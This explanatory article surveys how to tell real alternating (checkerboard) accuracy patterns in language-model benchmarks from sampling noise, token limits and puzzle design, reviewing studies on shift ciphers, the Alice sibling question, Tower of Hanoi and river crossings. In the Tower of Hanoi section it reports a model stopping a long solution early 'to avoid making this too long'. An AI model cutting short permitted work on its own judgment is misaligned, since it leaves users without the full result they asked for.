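Averaging over repeated attempts steadies a score, but slowly. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempted every problem in a competition set eight times with each of three seeds. The average scores for the three seeds were 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%. When four competition sets were pooled, the averages were 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%. Pooling made the score much steadier for the same reason that an average over many cells is steadier than any one cell.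 Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that even two sets of five runs on a 30-question test can give quite different results.

Scores can vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, is set to zero. This setting is a common remedy for variation because the model then always picks the most probable token, so in principle every run should be the same. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies, such as searching through several chains of thought, 30 times each on six tasks. In the cases where they compared temperatures, scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7. They suspect the computing services are responsible, for example through the way a provider groups requests. On one task, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs.

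Their results also show how many runs a stable average needs. The median width of the models' 95% intervals shrank from about 5 points with three runs to 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with thirty. Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise recommend at least ten runs. But these widths and the recommendation concern repeated runs on a fixed set of questions, and Wang points out that such runs can't reveal data noise. A cell's interval must also account for the choice of problems.

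Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points. If researchers ran all even sizes on one cluster and all odd sizes on another, the difference in hardware alone could create a checkerboard. Running the cells in random order with identical settings prevents this.

### A grid with no pattern

The table shows how much of a checkerboard chance alone can produce in a 6 × 6 grid where a model's true accuracy is 60% in every cell. The grid has 36 cells and 60 pairs of neighbours. Results are given for different numbers of new problems per cell, with one attempt at each problem. The interval is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, for a cell where the model solves exactly 60% of the problems.

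| Problems per cell | Interval for one cell | Neighbouring pairs at least 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% | about 15 |
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 4 or 5 |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | practically none |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | practically none |

With 20 problems per cell, one pair will typically differ by 40 points or more. Showing only the most striking pair would convincingly make a model appear to solve one setting and fail the next, but it would not be evidence that the model does so.

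Published sweeps cover most of this range. *Stuck in the Matrix* used ten runs per setting. That was enough to show that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% on the five smallest grids to 22% on the five largest, but far too few to compare adjacent sizes. *OMEGA* (2025) used 100 mathematics problems per complexity level and found that accuracy declined steadily in four reasoning models of that time.

With 60 pairs, the usual 5% threshold is too lenient for each pair. The simplest correction is to divide that threshold by 60. A pair then has to differ by about 52 points to count as significant with 20 problems per cell, or about 16 points with 200.

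Corrections like this can change a study's conclusions. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested eleven models, including some from 2026. Every model scored lower on advanced problems than on easy ones, by 0.6 to 18.1 points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically significant for only one model under a standard test of means, and for four under a test that shuffled the difficulty labels. If the gap between easy and advanced problems is this uncertain, measuring gaps between individual neighbours requires much larger samples.

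### The alternation contrast

Instead of testing 60 pairs separately, one can ask a single question about the whole grid. Number the rows i and the columns j from 1 to 6, and call a cell even if i + j is even and odd if it is odd. These are the two colours of a chessboard. The alternation contrast is

C = mean accuracy of the even cells − mean accuracy of the odd cells

On a board that alternates between 90% and 30%, C is +60 or −60 points, depending on which colour is high. On the grid with 60% everywhere, C is zero apart from noise. Each mean covers 18 cells, so with 20 problems per cell the standard error of C is

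√(2 × 0.24 / (18 × 20)) = 0.037, or 3.7 points

Chance alone would rarely produce a contrast of more than about 7 points in either direction. With 200 problems per cell, the standard error falls to 1.2 points.

The contrast is precise because it uses every cell. At about 60% accuracy, detecting a 10-point difference between two particular cells with 90% probability takes about 500 problems in each. Detecting a 10-point contrast on the whole grid takes about 28 problems per cell. Both designs need around 1,000 problems in total, but the whole-grid design also shows whether the difference recurs across the grid.

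In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) used a contrast of this kind with one parameter, list length. They asked models to count the items in lists, and compared accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15. They had 20 lists for each combination of length and item type, which they consider too few to judge any one combination, but pooling gave them 300 even-length and 300 odd-length lists. For Qwen 2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, accuracy on the two sets differed by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 33 to 47.

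In this version of the contrast, the even lists are one item shorter on average, so any decline in accuracy with length also widens the gap. If accuracy never rises with length, the gap can be at most 33 points, which would require accuracy to fall from 100% at 10 items to 0% at 15, with every drop coming between an even length and the next odd one. A gap of 40 points is therefore too large for a decline alone to explain, though the lower end of the interval is close to the 33-point limit. A decline alone could have explained a gap of 20 points. Comparing each odd length with the average of its two even neighbours, such as 11 with 10 and 12, would remove the effect of any linear decline.

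### Removing the difficulty trend

A grid with two parameters automatically solves part of this problem. If it has an even number of rows and an even number of columns, each row and each column contains as many even cells as odd ones. Any trend that is the sum of a row effect and a column effect then cancels out of the contrast.

Other trends don't cancel. Suppose accuracy is 90% when i + j is at most 7 and 30% beyond that, because the model fails once the two parameters together make the problem too long. This diagonal cliff leaves 9 even cells and 12 odd cells on the high-accuracy side, so the contrast is −10 points even though accuracy doesn't alternate.

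Researchers can remove such a trend by fitting a surface that is smooth, or that never rises as either parameter grows, and subtracting it from the measured accuracies. If they know the number of steps in the shortest solution, they can fit accuracy as a function of that number instead. The residual in each cell is the part of its accuracy that the trend doesn't explain.

The fitted surface has to be stiff, because one flexible enough to pass through every cell would remove the checkerboard along with the trend. Even a surface constrained never to rise can fit part of an alternating pattern, because half the steps in that pattern are falls.

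A simulation can estimate how often a grid without any alternation would give a contrast as large as the measured one. The program treats the fitted trend as the true accuracy, draws new right and wrong answers for the same number of problems per cell, refits the trend and recomputes the contrast. It repeats these steps several thousand times.

### Moran's I

The contrast measures the size of an alternation in points but not how regular it is. A few extreme cells can produce the same contrast as a slight difference throughout the grid. Moran's I, a statistic from geography, measures how similar neighbours are. For each cell, let z be its accuracy minus the mean accuracy of the grid. With rook neighbours,

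I = (average of z × z′ over all neighbouring pairs) / (average of z² over all cells)

where z and z′ belong to the two cells of a pair. If neighbours tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and so is I. On a perfect checkerboard of two values, every pair has one cell above the mean and one below, and I is exactly −1. If the values are in random order, the expected result is slightly below zero, at −1/(n − 1) for n cells, which is −0.03 for 36 cells.

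A worked example from StatsRef's *Spatial autocorrelation* uses a grid with the same dimensions as the one above, with 18 black cells, 18 white cells and 60 neighbouring pairs. When the colours are clustered, only 6 pairs are unlike. In one random arrangement, 35 are unlike, which is close to the random average of 31. With equal numbers of each colour, I is the number of like pairs minus the number of unlike pairs, divided by 60. That gives (54 − 6)/60 = 0.8 for the clustered grid and (25 − 35)/60 = −0.17 for the random one. On a checkerboard, all 60 pairs would be unlike.

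The next table compares the two statistics on constructed 6 × 6 grids. In all but the last row, accuracy is 90% in high cells and 30% in low cells, with no sampling noise.

| Pattern | Alternation contrast (points) | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | +60 or −60 | −1 |
| Cliff halfway along one parameter | 0 | +0.80 |
| Diagonal cliff | −10 | +0.66 |
| One low cell in the middle | +3 or −3 | −0.04 |
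| Stripes: every second row is low | 0 | 0 |
| 60% everywhere, 20 problems per cell | 0, standard error 3.7 | −0.03, standard deviation about 0.12 |

Cliffs stand out because I is strongly positive. A single dip is almost indistinguishable from noise on both measures, so researchers have to find it by looking at the cell's own interval. Stripes are more worrying because both statistics are zero even though accuracy depends entirely on whether one parameter is odd or even. This happens because half of all neighbouring pairs match and half don't. Researchers should therefore also compare odd rows with even rows and odd columns with even columns, taking the same care about trends as in the list-counting test.

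Moran's I is also sensitive to a trend that hasn't been removed. Suppose average accuracy falls by 10 points per column, from 90% in the first to 40% in the sixth, and that even cells are 10 points above their column's average and odd cells 10 points below. The contrast is 20 points, but I is +0.34, which on its own would suggest a smooth decline. Subtracting each column's average removes the trend and changes I to −1.

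Noise, by contrast, moves I toward zero. On a board that alternates between 70% and 50%, the true value of I is −1, but with 20 problems per cell the measured value will be about −0.5, because random errors make up more than half of the variance. With 200 problems per cell it will be about −0.9. A moderate value can therefore mean an irregular pattern or just a small sample. A value near −1 can also come from differences too small to matter, since a board that alternates between 61% and 59% has an I of −1 if the measurements are precise enough. It makes sense to report I together with the size of the accuracy gap.

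To test whether I is lower than expected by chance, a program can shuffle the residuals among the cells many times and recompute I each time. The p-value is the share of results, including the measured one, that are at least as low as the measured one. Its minimum is therefore 0.01 with 99 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. The guide *Moran's I* warns that, for this reason, a p-value of 0.01 from 99 shuffles is not necessarily weaker evidence than one of 0.001 from 999. Shuffling treats all cells as equally noisy, which isn't quite true, because a cell near 50% varies more than one near 95%. The simulation from the fitted trend avoids this problem.

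### Repeating the test on fresh problems

A low p-value can still be misleading if the researchers chose the pattern after seeing the grid. They might have compared odd sizes with even ones, then multiples of three with other sizes, then large targets with small ones, and one of these comparisons is likely to look impressive by chance. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down the pattern found in the first grid, including which cells should be high, and then computing that one contrast on a second grid with new problems. With 20 problems per cell and no real alternation, the second contrast would exceed 7 points in the predicted direction only about 2.5% of the time.

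The accuracies of individual cells may agree less well between two independent grids than one would expect. On the board that alternates between 70% and 50%, their correlation would be only about 0.5 with 20 problems per cell, and about 0.9 with 200. If the contrast recurs, a weak correlation between two small samples is therefore not a reason to dismiss the pattern.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, tested eight models on 20 independently generated versions of its easy problems. Agreement between versions was 0.949, on a statistic that equals 1 when results match perfectly. This is reassuring about the generator but would not be enough to confirm a checkerboard, because the figure covers all models and conditions together. Large, stable differences between strong and weak models can produce high agreement even if the small differences between neighbouring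 settings are pure noise. Confirming a checkerboard requires computing the agreement within one model, on the residuals.

New problems from the same generator also have its faults. If the generator uses an ambiguous sentence only when a number is odd, accuracy will be low in the same cells of every new grid. To find such cases, researchers can vary material that shouldn't affect the result. Ait Hou and colleagues used five kinds of list at every length, including common English words, rare words and random strings. An effect of length should appear with several kinds of list, so one that appears only with rare words probably has more to do with the words.

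Repeated attempts at each problem can help explain a low cell. Suppose the cell's accuracy is 50%. If the model solves half of the problems every time and the other half never, the next step is to check what the unsolved problems have in common, because it may be a feature other than the parameters. If the model solves each problem about half the time, a few odd problems can't be the explanation.

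## Uneven accuracy across neighbouring problem settings in published experiments

No published experiment appears to show a full checkerboard. The closest is the list-counting test, in which Qwen 2.5-32B did far better on even lengths than on odd ones, but the test varied one parameter and compared only six lengths. Several other experiments have found accuracy that falls and then recovers as a parameter changes. Some of them used very few problems, and in one the puzzle itself gets easier again.

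### Shift ciphers and the familiar shift of 13

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter words at every shift from 1 to 25. The words came in five groups, from common ones such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 had one attempt at each of 100 words per group at each shift.

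Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 had zero accuracy at most shifts. When it decoded one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. A solver can undo a shift of 25 by going either back 25 places or forward one, which explains the recovery. If each place moved can introduce an error, the difficulty of a shift n is the smaller of n and 26 − n. This is greatest at 13, so accuracy should have been lowest at the shift where it jumped.

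Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the curve to a mixture of probability, memorisation and noisy reasoning. The model favours likely words, so it decodes common words more accurately than nonsense. Memorisation helps it with shifts it has often seen, especially 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers. Its reasoning is noisy because it follows a sound method but may make a mistake at any step. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a right answer, all three had statistically significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each).

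The evidence for memorisation depends heavily on results at a shift of 13, which is by far the most common shift online. However, moving 13 places forward or back gives the same letter. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 sometimes moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. At 13, that mistake still gives the correct letter, which could raise accuracy without any memorisation.

The letters that GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought help to decide between these explanations. Each row of the table gives the results for 100 words.

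| Shift | Words | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | Common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 solved 70% of the common words at a shift of 13 and 53% at a shift of 4, yet the letters it wrote before answering were right less often at 13 (16% against 26%). The extra right answers came after wrong letters. With common words, GPT-4 may have guessed the word from a few correct letters, such as STAY from STAZ. Nonsense words such as "xcbrouw" can't be guessed that way, but after writing wrong letters for them, GPT-4 still gave the right answer 19 times at a shift of 13 and only once at a shift of 4. It must have had another way to reach the answer, and the obvious candidate is a memorised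 mapping for the common shift. Shifting 13 places in the wrong direction still gives the right letter, but that would have made the letters more accurate at 13.

Each shift was tested on 500 words, which is enough to compare neighbouring shifts. GPT-4's accuracy was high at both ends of the range and low in the middle except for one peak, which is not a checkerboard pattern. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. GPT-4 also solved nearly every problem when it was given numbers instead of letters, along with the formula. It could therefore do the arithmetic at every shift, and its uneven accuracy came from working with letters.

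### Alice's brothers and sisters

The problems in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) take almost no steps to solve, which leaves little room for slips. In one, Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. The team made four variants of this question by changing the two numbers, neither of which exceeded 7. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one, so no variant is obviously harder than another.

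GPT-4 answered one variant correctly almost every time and another almost never, with 60 attempts at each, a gap too large to be due to chance. The gap appeared whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking, asked for only the final answer, or did neither. GPT-4's average over the four variants, 48%, doesn't show this gap. GPT-4o (59%) and Claude 3 Opus (51%) were also very uneven. Most other models of that period scored below 40%, and many never gave a right answer.

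To find out whether the numbers or the family relations were causing trouble, the team kept the opening sentence and changed the question:

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | 3 |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| How many girls are there in total? | 6 + 1 = 7 |

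On the three control questions, the large differences between variants mostly disappeared, and models that had failed the original did well. The question about girls is the most useful control because it needs the same addition and has the same answer as the original. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they were unreliable at seeing the family from the brother's point of view. The controls don't explain why this reliability should depend on the number of brothers and sisters.

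Later results suggest that some models had learned this question. The team published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly every variant, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a version that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. To test whether leaked questions could cause this pattern, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. That model went from almost no right answers to nearly perfect scores on most variants but still did badly on the version with Bob. So leaked examples can produce this pattern, though the experiment can't show that Anthropic's training data contained any.

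Reasoning models did better on average, but their accuracy remained uneven. The team tested them on six variants of a less familiar version of the problem, about male and female friends. The table compares their average accuracy on these variants, in percent, with their scores on two sets of competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
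| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the average of 0.3% means that the model failed every variant, so its accuracy was uniformly low, not uneven as in the other rows. Nezhurina and colleagues contradict themselves about o3-mini. They list it among the models with strong fluctuations in their introduction but report only weak ones in the caption to their results. They found the smallest fluctuations in o1-preview but couldn't rule out that it had seen similar questions.

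These are the largest well-measured differences between equally hard problems in any of the experiments here. They don't establish a checkerboard pattern, because four or six hand-picked combinations can't show how accuracy changes from one number to the next. A full grid of one to seven brothers by one to seven sisters has 49 cells, so 60 attempts at each would take only 2,940 short answers.

### Alternation from a handful of problems

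Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, come closer to describing a checkerboard. They tested seven models on generated algebra problems, changing one source of difficulty at a time. In one test, the models add K copies of the same number, such as 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 for K = 5. They write that Gemma 3 12B "alternates between passing and failing" as K grows, and take this as a sign that the model used its strategies inconsistently.

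Their more detailed results cover K = 5, 7, 10, 12, 18, 25, 60, 100, 150, 200 and 300. Gemma's accuracy was zero from K = 60 onwards, so any alternation could appear only among the first six values. These are a poor test of any regular pattern because they are unevenly spaced and run odd, odd, even, even, even, odd.

The samples are probably much smaller than the 50 problems per level that Patil and colleagues state. With 50 problems, every score would be a multiple of 2%, but they report scores of 17%, 67% and 25% in other tests, which match one right answer in six, four in six and one in four. Elsewhere they describe 50 problems per dimension, meaning per source of difficulty. That would give about six problems per level over eight levels and about four over twelve, which fits the odd percentages. The eleven values of K would then have four or five problems each. With five problems, a model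 with a constant accuracy of 50% would get at most one right 19% of the time and at least four right another 19% of the time, so chance alone could make it seem to pass at some values of K and fail at others.

More problems wouldn't help much unless the design changed. If the repeated number has a single digit, as in the published examples, each K allows at most nine different problems. The scoring also becomes more lenient as K grows, because the program accepts answers within 0.5% of the right one. An answer that leaves out one term passes when there are 300 terms but fails when there are 100.

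GPT-4o Mini's results are harder to dismiss as noise. Its accuracy collapsed, returned to 100% at K = 100, and then fell back to zero. Patil and colleagues suggest that it sometimes replaced the repeated addition with multiplication, calculating K times the number. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did this every time, since it scored 100% at every K. But multiplication still requires the correct K. If GPT-4o Mini miscounted the terms in long sums and always multiplied by 100, it would be right at K = 100 and wrong at 60, 150, 200 and 300. This explanation could be tested by checking whether its wrong answers are 100 times the repeated number.

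The N-queens puzzle involves placing N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. In *PRIME*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on boards from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, using a prompt that spelled out the rules and a checking procedure. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% on the smallest board to 79.4% on the largest, but Qwen3-Coder-30B had local peaks at N = 8 (97%) and N = 10 (93%). Eight queens is the textbook version of the puzzle, so familiarity is one possible explanation, and an advantage for even boards is another.

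Both explanations are premature. The team used 200 boards for nine sizes, or about 22 per size. At an accuracy of 94%, roughly this model's average, the standard error for 22 boards is 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point difference between the two peaks and more than enough to create such peaks by chance. The score of 97% is also puzzling. With 22 boards, 21 right answers make 95% and 22 make 100%, so 97% isn't possible unless the model attempted some boards more than once or the team smoothed the results.

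The task also tests little of the N-queens puzzle. The model sees a board with every queen except the last in place, and has to choose the last queen's column. Suppose the first three queens on a 4 × 4 board stand in columns 2, 4 and 1. Only column 3 is free, and since every board in the test has a solution, the last queen must go there. A solver can therefore ignore the diagonals and just find the missing number, and having read about the eight-queens problem gives no clear advantage at that.

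### Ten disks, twelve disks and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple's puzzle study, by Shojaee and colleagues, drew more attention than any of these experiments, mainly for the sharp drops in accuracy it reported. It also found uneven performance on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 reasoning model, made more than 100 correct moves before its first illegal one when the puzzle had 10 disks, but fewer than 50 when it had 12.

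The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the 10 smallest disks to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the solution to the 10-disk puzzle. If Claude was following the shortest solution in both puzzles, it failed at 12 disks on moves that it had written correctly at 10. Something about the larger number must then have changed how the model approached the task, because the moves were no harder, and confusion about whether the number of disks is odd or even can't explain the failure when 10 and 12 are both even.

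However, this is a single pair of sizes. Accuracy was close to zero at both, and only the position of the first error differed. The team ran 25 attempts per size, and Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that the team published averages without confidence intervals.

#### Did the models run out of space?

Critics argued that the cliffs were an effect of the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that models can write only a limited number of tokens, while the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disk. An early version assumed that the models rewrote the growing list of moves at every step, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop them at 6 or 7 disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers objected that the models didn't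 work that way. The corrected calculation assumes a single list with 10 tokens per move, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before that, but argues that they chose to stop. In one rerun, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the errors come too early for token limits to explain them. An 8-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and models typically failed at around move 40. A model that merely cut its answer short would leave an incomplete list of legal moves, but these lists contained illegal ones. The team nevertheless removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised study. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used the same puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens and also concluded that token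 limits were not the main constraint.

Khan and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that small errors add up. A model that makes each move correctly 99.99% of the time would finish the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. Such errors can even imitate a cliff. Moving n + 1 disks means moving n disks, then the largest, then n disks again. If p is the chance of making one move correctly and S(n) the chance of solving n disks, then

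S(n + 1) = p × S(n)²

Since p is close to 1, each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. The table starts from a hypothetical model that solves 95% of 5-disk puzzles, which means it makes about one mistake every 600 moves.

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 |
| Solved | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 18% | 3% |

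On a chart with one point for each number of disks, this would look like a sudden collapse between 8 and 11 disks, although the model is no worse at any single move. The drops in the Apple charts therefore look sudden partly because of the choice of horizontal axis.

A constant error rate still doesn't fit the measurements. If the first error typically comes around move 40, the model makes about one mistake every 40 moves. At that rate it would solve only 46% of 5-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks, which also agrees with the comparison between 10 and 12 disks. Random token sampling didn't cause the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 failed at 8 disks with temperature set to zero, while with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9.

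#### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of the moves themselves, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the general procedure. But this program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it is a different skill from following it for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether models could follow the algorithm by putting it in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Its solutions are much shorter, with 24 moves for four checkers of each colour.

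Khan and colleagues think it is unfair to forbid tools. In their trials, o4-mini without tools sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run its own programs, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs of travellers and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and found another. GPT-4o had the same tools but submitted an invalid solution without detecting the error. These are individual conversations, so they give no success rates. Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools would hide what they wanted to measure. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Letting the model write code makes sense if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but not if it is to test whether a chain of thought reliably carries out a procedure.

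In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid long answers without adding tools. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks. Success declined as disks were added, and the model still failed from around 8 disks, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks onwards. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

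#### River crossings that nobody can solve

The critics were clearly right about River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original study included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their conclusion still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings.

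Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only, again with ten trials each.

| Pairs | Places in the boat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2 | Little difficulty |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | Lowest success, longest chains of thought |
| 6 or more | 3 | No solution exists |
| Up to 100 | 4 | Reliable success |

As the number of pairs increases, accuracy falls at 4 and 5 and then recovers completely. The size of the boat explains this better than a template that fails at those two numbers. With four places, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rule. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings but only repeats the same routine. With three places there is no such routine, and few sequences of crossings are safe. The dip therefore comes from the puzzle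 itself, and a human solver would probably have it too.

All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier. Since OpenAI's Bubeck says newer models no longer fail these puzzles, the exact sizes at which accuracy collapsed are now mostly of historical interest.

### Cliffs and smooth declines

Other experiments found no sign of alternation. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a grid of problems about finding a route through a network of one-way links. They avoided puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi because their solutions grow so quickly that length and reasoning are hard to separate.

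The grid has two parameters. The number of branches is how many links leave the starting point. The lookahead is how many steps ahead a solver must search to be certain of the right first step. Suppose that links lead from 5 to 3 and 4, from 3 to 6, and from 4 to 1. To get from 5 to 6, the solver has two branches and must look two steps ahead to see that 3 is the right one. If the network is a single line, the lookahead is 1 however long the line is, because there is only one way forward.

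NLGraph, an older collection of network puzzles, made the models look better than they were because its problems needed little lookahead. On its hard problems, o3-mini found 99% of the routes and DeepSeek-R1 found 96%. Those networks are large, but their average lookahead is below 2. The new collection, DeepRD, has lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. Accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough. It also fell sharply on long single lines, where the solver only has to keep copying the next link. These lines have no branches to search, so the models must have failed at carrying out many simple steps.

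Each cell contains ten problems, which is enough to find a cliff, because accuracy stays low in all the cells beyond it, but too few to detect an alternation of 20 or 30 points between neighbours. All the branch numbers are also even, so the grid can't show whether accuracy differs between odd and even numbers. DeepRD is therefore good evidence for cliffs in the reasoning models of 2025 but provides little evidence about checkerboards. Rameshkumar and colleagues add that most networks and proofs they collected from real sources were simple enough to fall before the drop in accuracy.

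Patil and colleagues found an even sharper drop in accuracy when they asked for the sum of many small products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven models scored 100% with up to 12 products and 0% with 30 or more. They attribute this to a fixed limit on working memory in the design of language models, since models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters failed at the same point. That is a bold conclusion from so few problems per level. A model that writes down each product doesn't need to keep it in working memory, and a shared setting, such as a cap on answer length, could also make large and small models fail at the same point.

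Accuracy can also decline smoothly. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count items in long texts, with and without a chain of thought. With one, their accuracy closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy = (1 − α)(1 − γ)ᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the count requires, γ is the chance of failing at each step, and α is the chance of a failure unrelated to the count. If α is 2% and γ is 0.5%, accuracy is 89% at 20 steps and 59% at 100. On counts not used to fit it, the formula was typically off by 3.6 points. Without a chain of thought, accuracy changed less regularly, and a different formula was off by 15.2 points.

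This is what one would expect from a general procedure with occasional slips, and it fits the noisy reasoning that Prabhakar and colleagues found in shift ciphers. But the formula describes the median accuracy of several models, and each model answered only 30 requests per point. The median would hardly move if a single model's accuracy alternated by 40 points between odd and even counts, as Qwen 2.5-32B's did with lists.

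## Competing explanations of uneven accuracy and tests that separate them

Suppose that a model solves most of the problems in one cell and few of those in the next. The conclusion that it is using a template rests on four premises:

1. The model's accuracy really differs between the two cells.
2. The problems in both cells are equally hard.
3. The model uses the same routine in both cells.
4. That routine gives right answers in only one of them.

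If all four are true, the routine is a template by definition. If any of them is false, something else may explain the gap. Sampling noise can create a gap that isn't real, and larger samples correct for that, but they don't help when the test itself lowers accuracy in only some cells.

### Chains of thought cut off by a token limit

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, invented names for logical operators and gave models the definition of each one. An operator takes two true-or-false values and returns one. ZENT, for example, returns "true" when exactly one of its inputs is true, so it is XOR under a new name. Each problem applies an operator several times in a row. ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D applies ZENT three times, so it has depth 3.

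With a limit of 256 tokens per reply, GPT-4o solved 98% of the XOR problems at depth 5 but only 44% of the ZENT problems, which used an unfamiliar name for XOR. The gap arose because the limit cut off the ZENT replies, not because the model knew XOR only by its name. When the team raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, accuracy on ZENT rose to 100%. The new name had made the replies longer (357 tokens on average, compared with 187 for XOR). The ZENT replies had a standard deviation of only 35 tokens, so nearly all of them must have exceeded the first limit. The 44% is about what guessing would give with two possible answers, probably because the scoring program picked up a stray "true" or "false" from unfinished replies.

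Token limits distort other tests too. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 59.6% with 512. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that a limit of 4,096 tokens still cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of the questions in GPQA, a hard science test, but cut off Llama-3.3 70B on only 0.5%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that four reasoning models reached even a 32,768-token limit on 7% to 11% of their attempts at AIME problems, and on fewer than 1% of their attempts at MATH-500 problems.

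An unfinished chain of thought can lead to lower accuracy than no written reasoning. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that with half the token budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a cut-off chain and 53% without written reasoning.

A token limit would normally produce an accuracy cliff, because larger problems need longer chains. It would produce a checkerboard only if chain length rose and fell from cell to cell. This is plausible, because in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a distilled model finished 22 of 50 MATH-500 problems in under 750 tokens but used more than 4,000 on 11 others. If a small change in a parameter made such a model switch from short chains to very long ones, accuracy could drop in one cell and recover in the next, but no published grid appears to show this.

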